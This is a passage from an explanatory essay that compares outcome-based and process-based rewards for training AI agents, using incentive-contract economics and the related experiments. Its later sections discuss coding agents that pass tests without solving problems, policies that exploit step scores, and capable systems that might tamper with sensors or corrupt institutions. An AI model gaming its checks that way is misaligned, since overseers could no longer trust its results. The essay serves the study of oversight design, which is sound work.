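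Squared error also doesn't show how the bias affects the final policy. Suppose the step reward is 1 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. This biases the initial slope by 0.05 but does no lasting harm, because the right answer always gets a higher reward. If instead the rewards are correct for 90 questions and reversed for the other ten, the policy quickly reaches a score of 90 and stays there. Learning from the total score with a baseline gave an expected score of 84 after 100 episodes and 98 after 400, and it overtakes the faulty step rewards after about 160 episodes.

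A developer with a small budget might reasonably accept a score of 90, but one who can run 400 episodes would do better to reward only the outcome, or could use step rewards at first and then remove them.

### Whether riskier jobs carry weaker incentives

The risk-sharing argument predicts that, other things being equal, employers tie pay less closely to results in riskier jobs, but studies of workers give this only weak support. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) reviewed 11 studies of executives and other recipients of stock options, of which three found the predicted relationship, three found the opposite and five found neither. All three studies of sharecroppers contradicted the prediction, finding that farmers kept a larger share of the harvest where returns were more variable. Three of five studies of franchising found more of it in riskier settings,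 which also contradicts the prediction because franchisees' pay depends more on results than that of managers in company-owned shops.

The way workers choose jobs could hide the predicted effect. If people who tolerate risk choose risky jobs, their employers can give them strong incentives at little cost. The Academy cites a study of farming contracts in Renaissance Italy that supported the theory once it accounted for which tenants grew the riskier crops.

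Laboratory experiments can remove this problem. Corgnet, Hernan-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Against the Odds!*, asked 237 participants for the lowest fixed payment they would accept alongside a given share of an uncertain result. On average, participants wanted more fixed pay when luck had a larger effect, at every combination of share and probability tested. Individual choices were less consistent, with participants asking for more in 50 percent of comparisons, the same in 31 percent and less in 20 percent. Even when their choice at the smaller level of luck was risk-seeking, they asked for more at the larger level 60 percent of the time.

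The experiment tests whether people want compensation for risk, since the researchers set the shares and a computer chose the effort. In *Reference Points and the Tradeoff between Risk and Incentives* (Dohmen, Non and Stolp, 2021), participants instead chose their own contracts for typing sequences of numbers. A higher rate per sequence came with lower fixed pay. More risk-averse people chose lower rates, as the theory predicts, but adding luck to the results didn't lower the chosen rates on average. When luck mattered more, productive workers chose lower rates and unproductive workers chose higher ones.

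Dohmen and colleagues suggest that people have an earnings target. Someone who expects to miss it may gamble, while someone who expects to exceed it will play safe. In a second experiment, they changed the target by telling participants about a fixed payment they could have received instead. When that payment was low, adding risk led participants to choose lower rates. When it was high, they tended to choose higher ones, but this increase wasn't statistically significant.

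People often want compensation for risk, but riskier jobs don't reliably have weaker incentives. Employers must have other reasons for choosing whether to pay for inputs or results.

### When the employer doesn't know the right actions

Prendergast proposes that employers pay for results when they don't know what the worker should do. The example is a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so it directs the manager there, monitors the work and pays mainly a salary. It knows much less about Armenia, so it leaves the decisions to the local manager and ties pay to the project's profit.

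The formal model makes everyone risk-neutral, which rules out the usual argument. Suppose there are two possible tasks, and the return on each follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The worker knows both returns and the employer knows neither. If the employer picks a task, its expected return is zero. A worker who receives the result will pick the better task, which has an expected return of

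σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ

Paying for results is best when this gain exceeds the extra cost of measuring results instead of effort, with a small adjustment for the worker's own preferences between tasks. Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for paying for results because it raises σ. A more complex job also strengthens the case, and with three possible tasks the gain is 0.85σ.

This argument applies to developers too, since it doesn't depend on risk aversion. A developer could reward the correct command at each of a coding agent's 150 steps if they knew those commands, but usually they don't. Rewarding a familiar procedure instead could stop the agent from finding a better one. The main difference is that Prendergast's worker already knows which task is best, while the developer has to run episodes for a policy to discover it.

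Prendergast also notes that the conclusion can reverse if the Armenian manager can easily falsify the accounts, since paying for reported profit may then be worse than supervising the work. A coding agent is in the same position when it can pass the tests without solving the problem. Agrawal and colleagues make the same qualification when they describe outcome rewards as difficult to hack if the program checking the result is trustworthy. A developer has a better reason to look at the steps when the policy can cheat the outcome check than when the check is merely noisy.

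### The oversight argument

Stuhlmüller and Byun prefer process-based training even when outcomes are available. They worry that a capable enough system trained on an outcome measure will eventually find ways to raise the measure without doing what people want, such as tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. They would divide a long task into short pieces that people can understand, and judge each piece by how well it does its own job. They compare this with the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, rather than because they had seen many similar telescopes succeed.

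*Thoughts on process based supervision* traces the idea through Ought's essay and the writing of Holden Karnofsky, who credits it mainly to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. According to a 2025 update to the post, people now also call it MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The system learns to take steps that an overseer approves after considering their likely long-term effects, but it receives no reward for the effects themselves.

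The oversight argument is different from the one about slow learning. A developer who only wants faster learning can use a critic or a potential-based reward, both of which train the system toward the policy that earns the most outcome reward. If that policy cheats the outcome measure, these methods help the system learn to cheat sooner. The oversight argument requires changing the reward so that cheating is no longer rewarded. More data reduces gradient noise but worsens the oversight problem, because it gives the system more opportunities to discover a flaw in the outcome measure.

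In 2023, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* suggested that judging a model's steps might make it both more capable and better aligned, though OpenAI said it didn't know whether the results would extend beyond mathematics. Those results came from ranking finished solutions, but policies trained on step scores have since learned to exploit them. Process-based oversight therefore needs judgements that stay reliable when a system trains against them.

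Rewarding the steps may also reduce measured performance. Ought concedes that training a whole system on its final results can almost always improve its score on any one metric. A developer who accepts the oversight argument may have to settle for a lower score to get a system whose work people can check.
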